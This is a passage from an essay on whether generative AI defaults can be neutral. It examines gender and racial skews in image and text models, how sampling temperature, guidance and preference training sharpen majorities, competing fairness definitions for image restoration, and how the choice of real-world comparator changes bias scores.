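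Choi and colleagues conclude that the models' defaults implicitly over-represent middle-aged and white people. A less dramatic explanation is that adding "for middle-aged people" to the prompt changes the car very little because few design stereotypes go with it. The default car would then be for nobody in particular. Even so, mentioning women changes the car more than mentioning men does in four of the five models.

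The evidence from text comes from children's stories. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six language models to continue a line in which an animal says it must go to the farm, kitchen, river or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the line didn't give its gender. The researchers sorted 23,800 stories by the pronouns used for the animal. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, shows the male share of the animals given a gender.

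| Who wrote the stories | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People in a survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

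The models often left an animal's gender open, as text allows, but when they specified one, it was nearly always male. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a precaution against bias, but they had no way to check this. In *'Virtually Absent'*, Nield (2026) quotes Walsh as saying that outsiders can only "poke at" these largely proprietary models.

The survey covered 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who continued almost the same line as the models did. Finkley and colleagues describe the models as six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but people saw only the river version. In river stories, 2.8% of the models' animals were female, so the models were a little under five times less likely than people to write one.

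According to Nield, male animals appeared twice as often as female ones in an earlier count of 300 popular children's books, a male share of about 67%. The University of Washington (2026) adds that cats, ducks and birds in those books were slightly more often female. The models called birds "it" or used no pronoun in 96.3% of stories, so they were not reproducing the pattern in children's books.

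### No single default to fall back on

Systems trained on large parts of the web sometimes have similar defaults, as with the white faces from both commercial systems and the male installers from all five open models. On other attributes they differ widely, and we would expect more agreement if leaving a model alone simply revealed what was in the world's pictures and writing. When the prompt is "a person", one system draws women 93.7% of the time and another 29.4%, so "the data" doesn't determine a single default for gender. Models from the same developer can also differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 40.2% of its animals a male pronoun, while its GPT-5.1 gave 65.2%.

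A defender could reply that these differences only show that some companies have interfered. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* suggests, for example, that Google may have overcorrected an earlier male bias while GPT stayed closer to its training data. This is speculation, because neither company opened its training process to inspection, but it could be right.

The claim that reproducing the training data is neutral doesn't work for OpenAI's two GLIDE models, which had the same settings and differed only in whether their training images were filtered. Nobody corrected the gender of either model's outputs, yet the CEOs they generated were noticeably different. Even the model trained on unfiltered images learned from a particular collection with particular captions, and a different collection could have given it another default.

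### Is leaving the model alone less of an intervention?

A defender can accept all this and still say that leaving a trained model alone interferes less than correcting it. Most people think doing harm is worse than allowing a similar harm. Pushing a stranger into a river, for example, is worse than walking past one who has already fallen in. If a model does any harm by drawing mostly male judges, perhaps a developer who corrects nothing is only allowing it.

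This distinction helps the passer-by because the stranger was in danger anyway, but it doesn't help someone who created the danger. A driver who parks on a hill without using the handbrake can't say that he merely allowed the car to roll. A company that builds an image model is usually in the driver's position, because it chose the training images, the filters and the raters, and it runs the system that generates each new picture of a judge. When OpenAI's filters removed more images of women than of men, leaving the result alone would have meant keeping an effect the company had caused.

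The distinction matters more for a small firm that puts someone else's model in its app. The firm didn't choose the training images and may not be able to retrain the model, so it is closer to the passer-by. But it did choose the model, and now that audits are available, it can decide whether to use the one that draws 94% women or the one that draws 29%.

It also matters whether the developer knows about the effect. OpenAI called the effect of its filters unexpected, and it would be harsh to treat an unforeseen side effect as a policy. But a developer that has measured the effect and leaves it in place does so knowingly.

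The best remaining argument for leaving the model alone is about the developer's intent. A company that filters out sexual images isn't trying to set the number of women, whereas a company that makes half the judges in its images women is. People may reasonably worry more about companies that choose such numbers than about companies that inherit them, particularly when the attribute is politically contested. A correction can also go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. These are good reasons for restraint and may sometimes be decisive, but they depend on judging that the risks of deliberate steering outweigh the harm of a lopsided default, and someone who rarely appears in the images might judge differently.

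Even a developer who decides not to correct what the model learned from its data has to set how the software chooses among the outputs the model assigns probabilities to. If most judges in the data were men and the software always chose the most likely output, every judge it produced would be a man.

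## Is it neutral to draw at random in proportion to what is likely?

In June 2020, somebody gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns small, blurry pictures of faces into sharp ones. It returned a picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) described similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* adds that the program turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

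A blurred face is like an underspecified prompt because it leaves open details that the sharp picture will show. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain in *PULSE* that many sharp faces shrink to the same blurry one. Earlier programs tended to average the possibilities, which gave smooth, vague faces. PULSE instead produces one definite face. It starts from a random face made by StyleGAN, a generator trained on photographs from Flickr, and adjusts it in 100 steps towards one that shrinks to the blurry original.

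Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the photographs, writing that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." Timnit Gebru, an expert in algorithmic bias, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," as recorded in the AI Incident Database. According to Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), in The Gradient, LeCun then explained that he had meant only this particular program. If he was right about this program, only the data needed fixing, and the step from what the model had learned to what it showed did no harm.

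Menon and colleagues' tests mostly support LeCun. They moved the search to other regions of StyleGAN's range and started it from many random points, and neither seemed to help. PULSE also found some matching face almost as often for Black people (79.2% of attempts) as for white people (83.4%). Menon and colleagues concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, and cited an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white.

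Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, ran a cleaner test with cats and dogs. They trained three generators, on pictures that were 20%, 50% and 80% cats. Then they shrank new pictures, mixed in the same proportions, and restored them both with PULSE and with proportional sampling, which draws a picture at random according to its probability given the shrunken one. In the extreme case they shrank each picture to a single pixel, which carries almost no information about the species. The table shows the share of cats among the restored pictures, calculated from the paper's error counts.

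| Cats in the training pictures | Cats restored by PULSE | Cats restored by proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 21% |
| 50% | 36% | 52% |
| 80% | 100% | 77% |

Both methods used the same generator in each row, so the data can't explain the difference between the columns. The data still matter, because PULSE favoured whichever animal, cat or dog, was in the majority. But balancing the data isn't always enough. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained the generator on faces spread almost evenly over seven racial categories and gave PULSE blurred images with no information about race. Software classified almost all the faces PULSE returned as Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic, and none as white.

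### How a best guess enlarges a majority

Jalal and colleagues give a simple reason why a program designed to be right as often as possible will enlarge majorities. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that the blur is never more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Even for the most cat-like blur, the probability of a dog is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

The best guess is therefore always a dog, so the program never draws a cat, even though its estimates about the animals are perfectly accurate. PULSE starts at random and accepts any realistic face that fits, so it doesn't strictly choose the best guess. The example explains why such a result can happen, but it doesn't describe how PULSE works.

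Most generative models neither guess like this nor sample proportionally. They do something in between, which I will describe with the word sharpening: any step that makes the likeliest value more frequent in the outputs than it was in the learned distribution. The simplest way to sharpen is to raise each share to a power and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. For shares of 60% and 40%, the third power gives

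0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 77%,

which leaves 23% for the minority. The eighth power gives about 96% and 4%. As the power increases, the result approaches the best guess.

### Where today's systems sharpen

Language models have a setting called temperature. Before drawing each token, the software raises the probabilities to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescales them to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, so the draw is proportional. A temperature of one third cubes them before rescaling, which turns a 60% chance that the judge takes off "his" robe into 77%. As the temperature approaches zero, that chance approaches 100%.

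Image models sharpen their distribution through guidance. At each step, the software makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as roughly a draw from a sharpened distribution. The pictures are clearer and match the prompt better, but rarer kinds of picture disappear.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* that guidance is meant to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) × p(y | x)ʷ, where x is a picture, y is the prompt and w is the guidance scale. The first term is how likely the picture is with no prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits it. Only the second term is raised to the power w, so guidance doesn't simply raise the shares of men and women to a power.

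Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no prompt draws 60 women for every 40 men, and that "judge" fits a picture of a man 1.5 times as well as a picture of a woman. At a guidance scale of 1, which amounts to proportional sampling, half the judges are men, as in the learned distribution. At a scale of 3, the ratio of men to women is (40/60) × 1.5³ = 2.25, so 69% are men.

Kim and colleagues prove that the group shares in this distribution stay the same at every guidance scale if the fit to the prompt is distributed identically across groups, which in practice it isn't. They compared low and high scales for 25 occupations, with four wordings each, on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. For occupations that are mostly male in the United States, more guidance increased the share of men in 75.0% of cases on Stable Diffusion 3 and 96.2% on FLUX.2. For mostly female occupations, it increased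 the share of women in 70.8% and 39.6% of cases, respectively. They trace the difference to the pictures the models make without a prompt, which skew female. More guidance tended to increase the share of women only for prompts that already yielded at least about 61% women on Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% on FLUX.2, and to reduce it for the rest.

The usual guidance scales, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, are well above 1. Users can often change them, so the same model can have several defaults. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a model by its largest gap from a reference share over a range of scales. The auditor has to set that share beforehand, and the paper suggests one half as an example.

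Preference training can sharpen a model more permanently. Developers typically reward a model for answers that raters like and penalise it for moving away from its original probabilities. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p × e^(r/β), where p is its original probability, r is its rating and β is the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favour answers that are already more probable under the untuned model, even among equally correct ones. If the rating includes a term a × log p for this tendency, the probabilities of otherwise equal answers become proportional to p^(1 + a/β). When a is twice β, the exponent is again 3, and collecting more ratings won't remove this sharpening.

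Recent studies have found this loss of variety in both images and text. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that when image models were trained on human preferences, styles, layouts, tones and people's identities became uniform across varied prompts. For text, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that training on example answers preserved variety and training on comparisons between answers reduced it. After the training on comparisons, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each got answers that all meant the same thing. Developers wanted some of this uniformity, since many of those questions have one right answer.

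Raters aren't the only cause. The same paper reports that one model often wrote about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno traced to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Although sharpening is common, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the human writing they are supposed to match.

### Four ways to be fair to a blurred face

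If best guesses and sharpening enlarge majorities, the obvious remedy is to sample in proportion to what is likely instead. Jalal and colleagues argue for this using four definitions of fairness. In their notation, x* is the true picture, y is the blurred version, x̂ is the restored picture, and cᵢ and cⱼ are groups of people.

- Representation demographic parity: a person's group survives restoration equally often, whichever group it is. Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x* ∈ cᵢ) is the same for every i.
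- Proportional representation: each group's share of the outputs equals its share of the inputs. Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ) for every i.
- Conditional proportional representation: the shares also match for each blurred picture taken separately. Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = Pr(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) for every i and y.
- Symmetric pairwise error: the program turns as many members of one group into another as the other way round. Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = Pr(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x* ∈ cᵢ) for every i and j.

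Under the conditional version, if 70% of the people whose photos could have produced a certain blurred image are women, then 70% of the faces restored from that image should be women's. A program that satisfies this also has symmetric errors, and any program with symmetric errors has proportional outputs.

All four sound reasonable, but in general no program can satisfy them all. This is easiest to see when the blur carries no information about the group, so the output can't depend on who was in the photograph. Suppose group A is 80% of the people and group B is 20%.

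| Rule | Outputs, A / B | Members of A restored as A | Members of B restored as B | Everyone restored to the right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 100 / 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Proportional sampling | 80 / 20 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Equal accuracy | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without information about who belongs to which group, members of A and B have the same chance of being shown as A. To be equally accurate for both groups, a model must therefore output A and B equally often, whereas proportional representation requires 80% A and 20% B. Proportional sampling does make the two kinds of error equally common. Members of A shown as B make up 16% of all people (0.8 × 0.2), and so do members of B shown as A. But these errors affect a fifth of group A and four-fifths of group B.

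Jalal and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises whenever one group is a majority and its members can't always be told apart from others in the blurred images. If accuracy is the same for every group, the same fraction of each group comes out as some other group. The other groups combined have fewer people than the majority, so even if all their errors came out as the majority, they wouldn't make up for the majority's losses. The majority's share of the outputs is therefore below its share of the people.

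Equal accuracy also depends on the list of groups. In the researchers' example, the list first has two groups, Asian and white people. With no information about which group a person belongs to, the program gives each group half of the outputs. If the list instead divides Asian people into South Asian and East Asian people, each of the three groups gets a third, so Asian people as a whole get two thirds, even though the people and photographs are the same. The researchers prove that when a group is divided in two, a program can be equally accurate under both lists only if it never confuses the two subgroups. A South Asian person restored as East Asian counts as an error on the longer list but a success on the shorter one. To be equally accurate under every possible list, the program would have to restore every picture perfectly.

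### The best formal candidate

Proportional sampling doesn't have this problem. Jalal and colleagues prove that it satisfies conditional proportional representation for every grouping at once, and that no other method does. If a method's outputs match the true probabilities for every possible set of pictures, it is drawing from the true distribution, which is what proportional sampling means. Although the result is arguably almost true by definition, the property is useful because nobody has to decide which groups count before the program runs.

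In one test, researchers restored blurred faces and only afterwards sorted them by age and glasses. The program had removed glasses from ten adults who wore them and added glasses to eight who didn't. It had no instructions about age or glasses. It would treat a judge's robe, hair and gender the same way, without a list of sensitive attributes or anyone's opinion about South Asians.

Drawing at random in proportion to what is likely is the strongest form of the "likely shares" sense of neutral. The data may be lopsided, but the method doesn't make the results more so. Every picture that fits the blur has a chance of being drawn, including the rare ones, and a user who dislikes the result can run the method again.

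### One user, one picture

Random draws match the intended proportions only over many runs, and a user may see only one. If 80% of a system's judges are men, someone who generates four portraits will see no women 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Jalal and colleagues suggest that users can rerun the program until a result represents them, or look at a whole collection of results. But a user who wants a female judge would need five runs on average, compared with 1.25 for a user who wants a male judge. Adding "woman" to the prompt is quicker, but only the user who wants a woman has to do it.

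Proportional sampling can also serve the user worse than a best guess. In the earlier example of a user with a particular gender in mind, where a man had a 70% probability, always drawing a man gave an expected rating of 8.2. Proportional sampling matches the user's idea with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which gives an expected rating of 7.48. A developer who chooses it has decided that something else justifies losing about 0.7 points per picture for this user, such as how the pictures look as a group or what happens to users who want a woman.

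For some requests, nobody would want a model to draw its answers in proportion to their probability. A language model that gives Canberra a 90% probability of being Australia's capital shouldn't name another city one time in ten. Some photographs on the web are blurred, badly cropped or watermarked, and a strictly proportional image model would produce pictures like those too. Developers use guidance partly to avoid them.

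A developer could sharpen focus and composition while leaving the gender mix alone, and Kim and colleagues' method does roughly this. It shifts the prediction made without a prompt along a direction that the model associates with "male" and "female", so that more guidance has less effect on the gender mix. On FLUX.2, this reduced the average change in the share of women across guidance scales from 15.9 percentage points to 8.4, with little change in image quality. But someone had to specify gender as the attribute to protect. Proportional sampling was attractive because it needed no list of such attributes, but a developer who wants to avoid making one must also accept watermarks in proportion to how likely they are.

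### Proportional to which distribution?

A lottery can be fair even though most people lose, as long as the draw is honest and the tickets are handed out fairly. Comparing proportional sampling to a lottery is therefore a good answer to the complaint about single pictures, but it doesn't show that the probabilities given to each option are fair.

The odds in this draw depend on the prior, which is the distribution a model has learned before it sees the blurred picture. The proof assumes that this prior is correct. In the experiments with unequal numbers of cats and dogs, the researchers met this assumption by choosing test pictures in the same proportions as the training pictures. If half the animals in the world are cats but 80% of the training pictures show dogs, the method will restore too many of the blurred pictures as dogs.

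Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested how much this matters for faces. They trained several restoration methods twice, once on the balanced collection and once on a smaller one that was more than 80% white, then tested them on equal numbers of faces from each category. With moderately blurred faces, the choice of collection made little difference to proportional sampling, which got the racial category wrong for 33% of faces after training on the mostly white collection and 31% after training on the balanced one. For another method, which used diffusion, the error rates were 68% and 36%. A moderately blurred face still contains a good deal of evidence, which can outweigh a poor prior.

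When the blurred images carried no information about race, the racial mix of the generated faces depended on the prior. Laszkiewicz and colleagues' measurements imply that after training on the mostly white collection, proportional sampling produced about 71% of faces in a single category, presumably white. After balanced training the shares were nearly equal, except that Black faces remained rare. Laszkiewicz and colleagues count any departure from equal shares as a failure in this test, so even a perfect proportional sampler would fail if it were trained on mostly white faces. That standard is another choice about the prior, and Jalal and colleagues' definitions don't require it.

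A text prompt is close to the case of an uninformative blurred image. The prompt "a portrait of a judge" gives no evidence about a particular judge's gender beyond what the model has learned to associate with the word "judge". Proportional sampling therefore reproduces those associations, including the effects of the filters and captions that shaped them.

Even for a single system, it isn't obvious which learned distribution should count. A language model has one set of probabilities after its main training and another after preference training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that loss of variety can come from later training data and the model's learned weights as well as from the sampling settings. Setting a preference-trained model's temperature to 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged, but the raters' tastes may already have sharpened them. Drawing from the earlier version would avoid that sharpening,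 but it would also discard whatever the developer wanted from the later training.

### A portrait of nobody

PULSE gave a wrong answer about the man in Obama's photograph, but a system can't be wrong about the gender of a judge who exists only in a prompt, because that judge has no true gender. Laszkiewicz and colleagues similarly argue that it isn't appropriate to score a result by its distance from one true picture, because many pictures fit the same text.

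Without a true picture, two of the four definitions can't be applied, because equal accuracy and symmetric errors both count how often a real person is put in the wrong group. The two proportional definitions still need something in place of x*. It could be the picture the user had in mind, but many users have no particular judge in mind, and those who already imagine men will mostly get men. It could also be a captioned picture from the training data, which can give different shares.

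The moral argument also changes when the portrait is imaginary. Jalal and colleagues say that their approach treats individuals equally and so represents groups in proportion to their size. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities should get particular attention, and that with two groups the smaller one always has the higher error rate. For blurred photographs, the individuals are the people in the photographs, and each has the same claim to come out looking like themselves. Nobody has that claim on an imaginary portrait, so the individuals treated equally must be other people, and the most natural candidates are real judges.

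## Is it neutral to match the real world?

If the pictures should represent real judges, a system could show men and women in the same proportions as in the profession. This is the "factual match" sense of neutral. One advantage is that the developer doesn't have to decide how many judges ought to be women, because a statistics office has already counted them, and anyone can check the pictures against the count. Matching the facts also removes distortions that the other rules pass on. In the earlier invented example, sampling in proportion to the training pictures would make 85% of the judges men, although men made up 70% of the country's real judges.

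The rule also seems fair to people who disagree about politics. Someone who wants more female judges and someone who is happy with the present number can agree on what that number is. Neither can complain that the developer is giving viewers a false idea of how many judges are women.

Before a developer can match a count, though, somebody has to decide whom to count.

### Which doctors?

The prompt "a doctor" specifies no country or year, so the table shows women's share of doctors in several populations it could refer to. The 2023 figures cover the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich countries, and come from its *Doctors by age, gender and category*. The American figures come from the trade publication Physicians Practice (2026), the Center for Research on Gender in the Professions' *Medical Professions* and the Becker Medical Library's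 *By the Numbers*. The Russian figure comes from the magazine Geographical.

| Population | Women's share of doctors |
|---|---|
| Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, 2023 | over 70% |
| Russia, since the 1950s | about 70% |
| OECD countries on average, 2023 | over 50% |
| United States, 2024 | 38.7% |
| United States, 2010 | 34% |
| Japan and South Korea, 2023 | about 25% |
| United States, 1900 | about 6% |

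A system that matched South Korea would draw a woman in about one in four pictures of doctors, while one that matched Estonia would draw a woman in more than two out of three. The range was even wider in 1960. About 70% of doctors in Russia were women, while the American share was probably still below 10%, since women earned only 5% of medical degrees there in 1952.

Most people who type "a doctor" presumably mean one working now, which rules out using figures from 1960. But current figures change too. According to the OECD, women made up 50% of doctors on average in 2021, and 2023 was the first year in which they were more than half.

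A model could match the whole world, which may seem the least parochial choice, but the OECD average can't stand in for a world figure because neither China nor India is a member. An average of countries' percentages can also differ from the percentage of all their doctors who are women. Suppose one country has a million doctors, 38.7% of whom are women, and another has 10,000, 70% of whom are women. The average of the two percentages is about 54%, but 39% of the doctors are women.

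The share of doctors who are women also depends on whether we count doctors or the hours they work. In the European Union, female doctors work about 10% fewer hours than male doctors on average. If half of a country's doctors are women and they work 10% fewer hours than the men, a patient who arrives at a random time has about a 47% chance of finding a woman on duty (0.45 / 0.95). The share also varies by specialty. Women are more common in general medicine and paediatrics than in surgery, so a picture set in an operating theatre should show a female doctor less often than a picture of a doctor with a sick child. An image model supplies the setting as well as the doctor, so the share it should match depends on another detail that the user left out.

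A developer could use the country the user is in, which is sensible for many requests. But that would be wrong for a Korean student illustrating an essay about Estonia, and the developer would still have to decide whether to count doctors or hours. All of these shares can be accurate at once, so a commitment to accuracy isn't enough to choose among them.

### Chief executives in the United States

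Naming the country doesn't settle the matter either. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model.

Whether that is too many depends on what it is compared with. Women are 33.0% of current chief executives in the United States and 49.8% of its residents, and an equal share for each gender category would be 50.0%. An evaluator could also decide that no particular share is right. Here all three percentages lead to the same complaint, but a model that wrote women 40% of the time would write too many by the first and too few by the other two.

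Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. Running the prompt more often gives a better estimate of what the model does, and better statistics give a better estimate of who chief executives are, but neither determines what distribution the model should produce. Zheng and colleagues also examine 13 standard definitions of fairness from research on automated decisions and find that none supplies the target. Those definitions concern decisions about existing people, such as loan applicants, who belong to a group before the software sees them and who later repay or don't. An invented chief executive has no group until the model assigns one, and there is no later outcome to check.

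An evaluator who wants a target therefore has to make four commitments:

1. What the assessment covers, and what it is for. Zheng and colleagues assess the mix of characters over many runs, for ordinary requests to invent someone in a present-day society.
2. Whose representation counts. They choose the residents of the place named in the prompt.
3. How to divide the shares among those people. They give every resident the same weight.
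4. How to measure the result. They use censuses and surveys, with rules for matching the words in a story to the categories in the statistics.

Their argument for residents starts from the prompt, which asks for an invented person with a certain job in a certain society. Over many runs, the model's characters show who can be imagined in that job there. All residents belong to that society, whatever work they do. On this view, if a system treats some kind of resident as incompatible with the job, someone has to justify that.

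The people who now run American companies got there through schooling, hiring, promotion and, in some cases, discrimination. Workforce statistics record the combined result without separating the causes that should shape a fictional character from those that shouldn't. An evaluator can still use current job-holders as the target, but has to defend a further aim, such as reproducing the workforce. Pointing out that the statistics are accurate doesn't defend that aim, because nobody disputes their accuracy.

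Equal weights then lead to population shares by simple arithmetic. If each resident has weight w, and category a contains n of the N residents, its share is

(w × n) / (w × N) = n / N.

The job doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The target for American nurses is therefore the same as for American chief executives, 49.8% women.

### Measuring the distance

To see how much the comparator matters, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 51,840 short texts. Each of the six models wrote stories and character sketches about six kinds of worker (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner) in 12 places. The models did this under two types of prompt, with 30 runs of each combination. Another language model labelled the characters, using only explicit statements in the text. One of the researchers checked 432 of the texts and judged about 90% of the labels correct.

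Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. The calculation averages the output shares q and the comparator shares p to get a midpoint m, measures how far each is from the midpoint, and averages the two results:

JSD(q, p) = ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) + ½ Σ p log₂(p/m), where m = (q + p)/2 and the sums run over the categories.

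Suppose a model makes every American chief executive a woman. The shares of women and men are 1 and 0 in the output and 0.33 and 0.67 among present chief executives, so the midpoint is 0.665 and 0.335. The output's divergence from the midpoint is log₂(1/0.665) ≈ 0.589, and the present chief executives' divergence from it is 0.33 × log₂(0.33/0.665) + 0.67 × log₂(0.67/0.335) ≈ 0.336. The average of the two, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.46. It is 0.31 when the same output is compared with American residents instead.

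Comparing a model's stories with job-holders instead of residents makes its chief executives look worse but its nurses look much better, even though the stories are the same. Women were 91% of American registered nurses in 2011, according to the Center for Research on Gender in the Professions. If a model makes every nurse a woman, the divergence is about 0.31 from residents but about 0.05 from the nursing workforce.

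Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in the models' American stories. Comparing the stories with job-holders instead of residents raised each model's average gender divergence by only 0.03 to 0.06, but the score for a typical job moved by 0.14 to 0.17, up for some jobs and down for others.

Their main results average the scores for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They exclude gender because the population sources record sex rather than gender. The last column of the table shows how much the typical individual score changed, up or down, when each category had an equal share instead of its share of the residents.

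| Model | Divergence from equal categories | Divergence from residents | Average change in individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.508 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.486 | 0.554 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.487 | 0.556 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.333 |

The models are far from the residents' shares. Chance can't explain the gap, since with this many runs a model that matched the shares perfectly would almost never have scored above 0.033. The choice of comparator matters more than the averages in the first two columns suggest, because they differ by at most 0.07 only as a result of rises and falls cancelling out. Zheng and colleagues also tried three pass marks, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Depending on the model and the pass mark, between 12.8% and 40.0% of the individual results,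 weighted as in the averages, passed with one comparator and failed with the other.

These scores come from prompts that told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, so they don't measure defaults. Without that instruction, the models nearly always gave the character a gender but usually left out the other three, which is possible in text. Only gender could then be scored, and its divergence from residents ranged from 0.116 to 0.291.

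Asking a model to state an attribute can also change which value it picks. In a separate experiment, models wrote characters who were nurses, engineers or chief executives in four places. Women made up 79% of Gemini's characters when the prompt didn't mention gender and 48% when it asked for the character's gender. Qwen's share of women rose from 57% to 79%.

Sexual orientation contributed most to the high averages. Claude's score for it was 0.933, in countries where between 94% and 98% of people are heterosexual. A score that high is possible only if hardly any of the characters were heterosexual. This may be because writers seldom mention a character's orientation unless the character is gay or bisexual, much as people writing captions seldom mention that somebody is white. A model told to name an orientation would then choose the ones that writers usually name. Zheng and colleagues didn't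 test this explanation.

A developer can match the real world only on attributes that officials have recorded. Zheng and colleagues had usable figures for religion in 11 of the 12 places, for sexual orientation in six, and for race or ethnicity in five. The racial categories come from each country's own census, so Brazil has *parda* (roughly, brown or mixed), which covers 45% of its residents, while Canada puts 73% of its residents in "not a visible minority". Nobody counts how many doctors have beards or look tired, so a developer has to set such attributes by some other rule.

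### Are residents the right people to count?

Zheng and colleagues concede that their preference for giving residents equal weight is open to challenge and "not a neutral fallback". They describe it as a premise that the words "in the United States" don't entail. Depending on the purpose, the people who count could instead be citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language, or everyone who sees the system's output. They also accept that residence is no more natural a fact than employment, since borders and migration have histories too.

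Zheng and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the purpose they declare. They say that their prompts are for representing a society in general, and it follows fairly easily that the outputs should match its residents. Had they said that the prompts were for showing what American workplaces look like, it would have followed just as easily that the outputs should match job-holders. "A chief executive in the United States" fits both purposes, and the evaluator's declaration doesn't show which one the user had. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could redefine the purpose to get a convenient target, but reply that critics at least have something definite to dispute when the purpose is published.

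The premise about compatibility also doesn't justify the specific shares. If no woman ever appears as a chief executive, a viewer might conclude that women and the job don't go together. But a few women would be enough to prevent that, so compatibility doesn't require 49.8%. That number comes from the separate decision to weight all residents equally and turn the weights into shares of characters. Zheng and colleagues are open about this step, and say that a critic who rejects equal weights without defending an alternative has no target. Such a critic might accept having no target and ask only that every group appear sometimes.

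Ignoring the job also works better for some attributes than for others. Children make up a fair share of any country's residents, yet nobody wants a system to show the same share of doctors as children. Likewise, an English rabbi should be shown as Jewish even though most residents of England and Wales aren't. Zheng and colleagues could answer that age and religion matter to those roles in a way that gender doesn't matter to running a company. That is surely right, and their framework allows for the distinction if somebody defends it, but someone still has to decide which attributes a job may affect.

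Matching the resident population also sacrifices some accuracy. A system that did so would make about half of its American nurses men. Although that reflects the US population, it misrepresents American nursing, and viewers who took the pictures as evidence about nurses would be misled. Matching the people who hold the job avoids that error but repeats whatever unfairness shaped the workforce. People who value accuracy can reasonably disagree about which is worse, and rechecking the data won't settle the disagreement.

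Even an evaluator who accepts residents needs a further step before calling a model unfair. Zheng and colleagues break the step into three gaps. Let q̂ be the shares observed in a test and q the shares the model would produce in the long run. Let S be the residents' shares in the available statistics, T the shares that a perfect count would give, and J the target that would survive comparison with every rival, if there is only one. Let d be the square root of the divergence, which behaves like an ordinary distance in that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Then

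|d(q̂, S) − d(q, J)| ≤ d(q̂, q) + d(S, T) + d(T, J).

The left side is the difference between the score an evaluator can calculate and the score that would justify a verdict. More runs shrink the first term on the right, and a better census shrinks the second. Collecting more data doesn't shrink the third term, which depends on whether residents and equal weights were the right choice.

### Filling gaps in a story

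Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the related question of what entitles readers of fiction to fill in details a story leaves out. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle's stories never mention Sherlock Holmes's liver, yet readers assume he has one.

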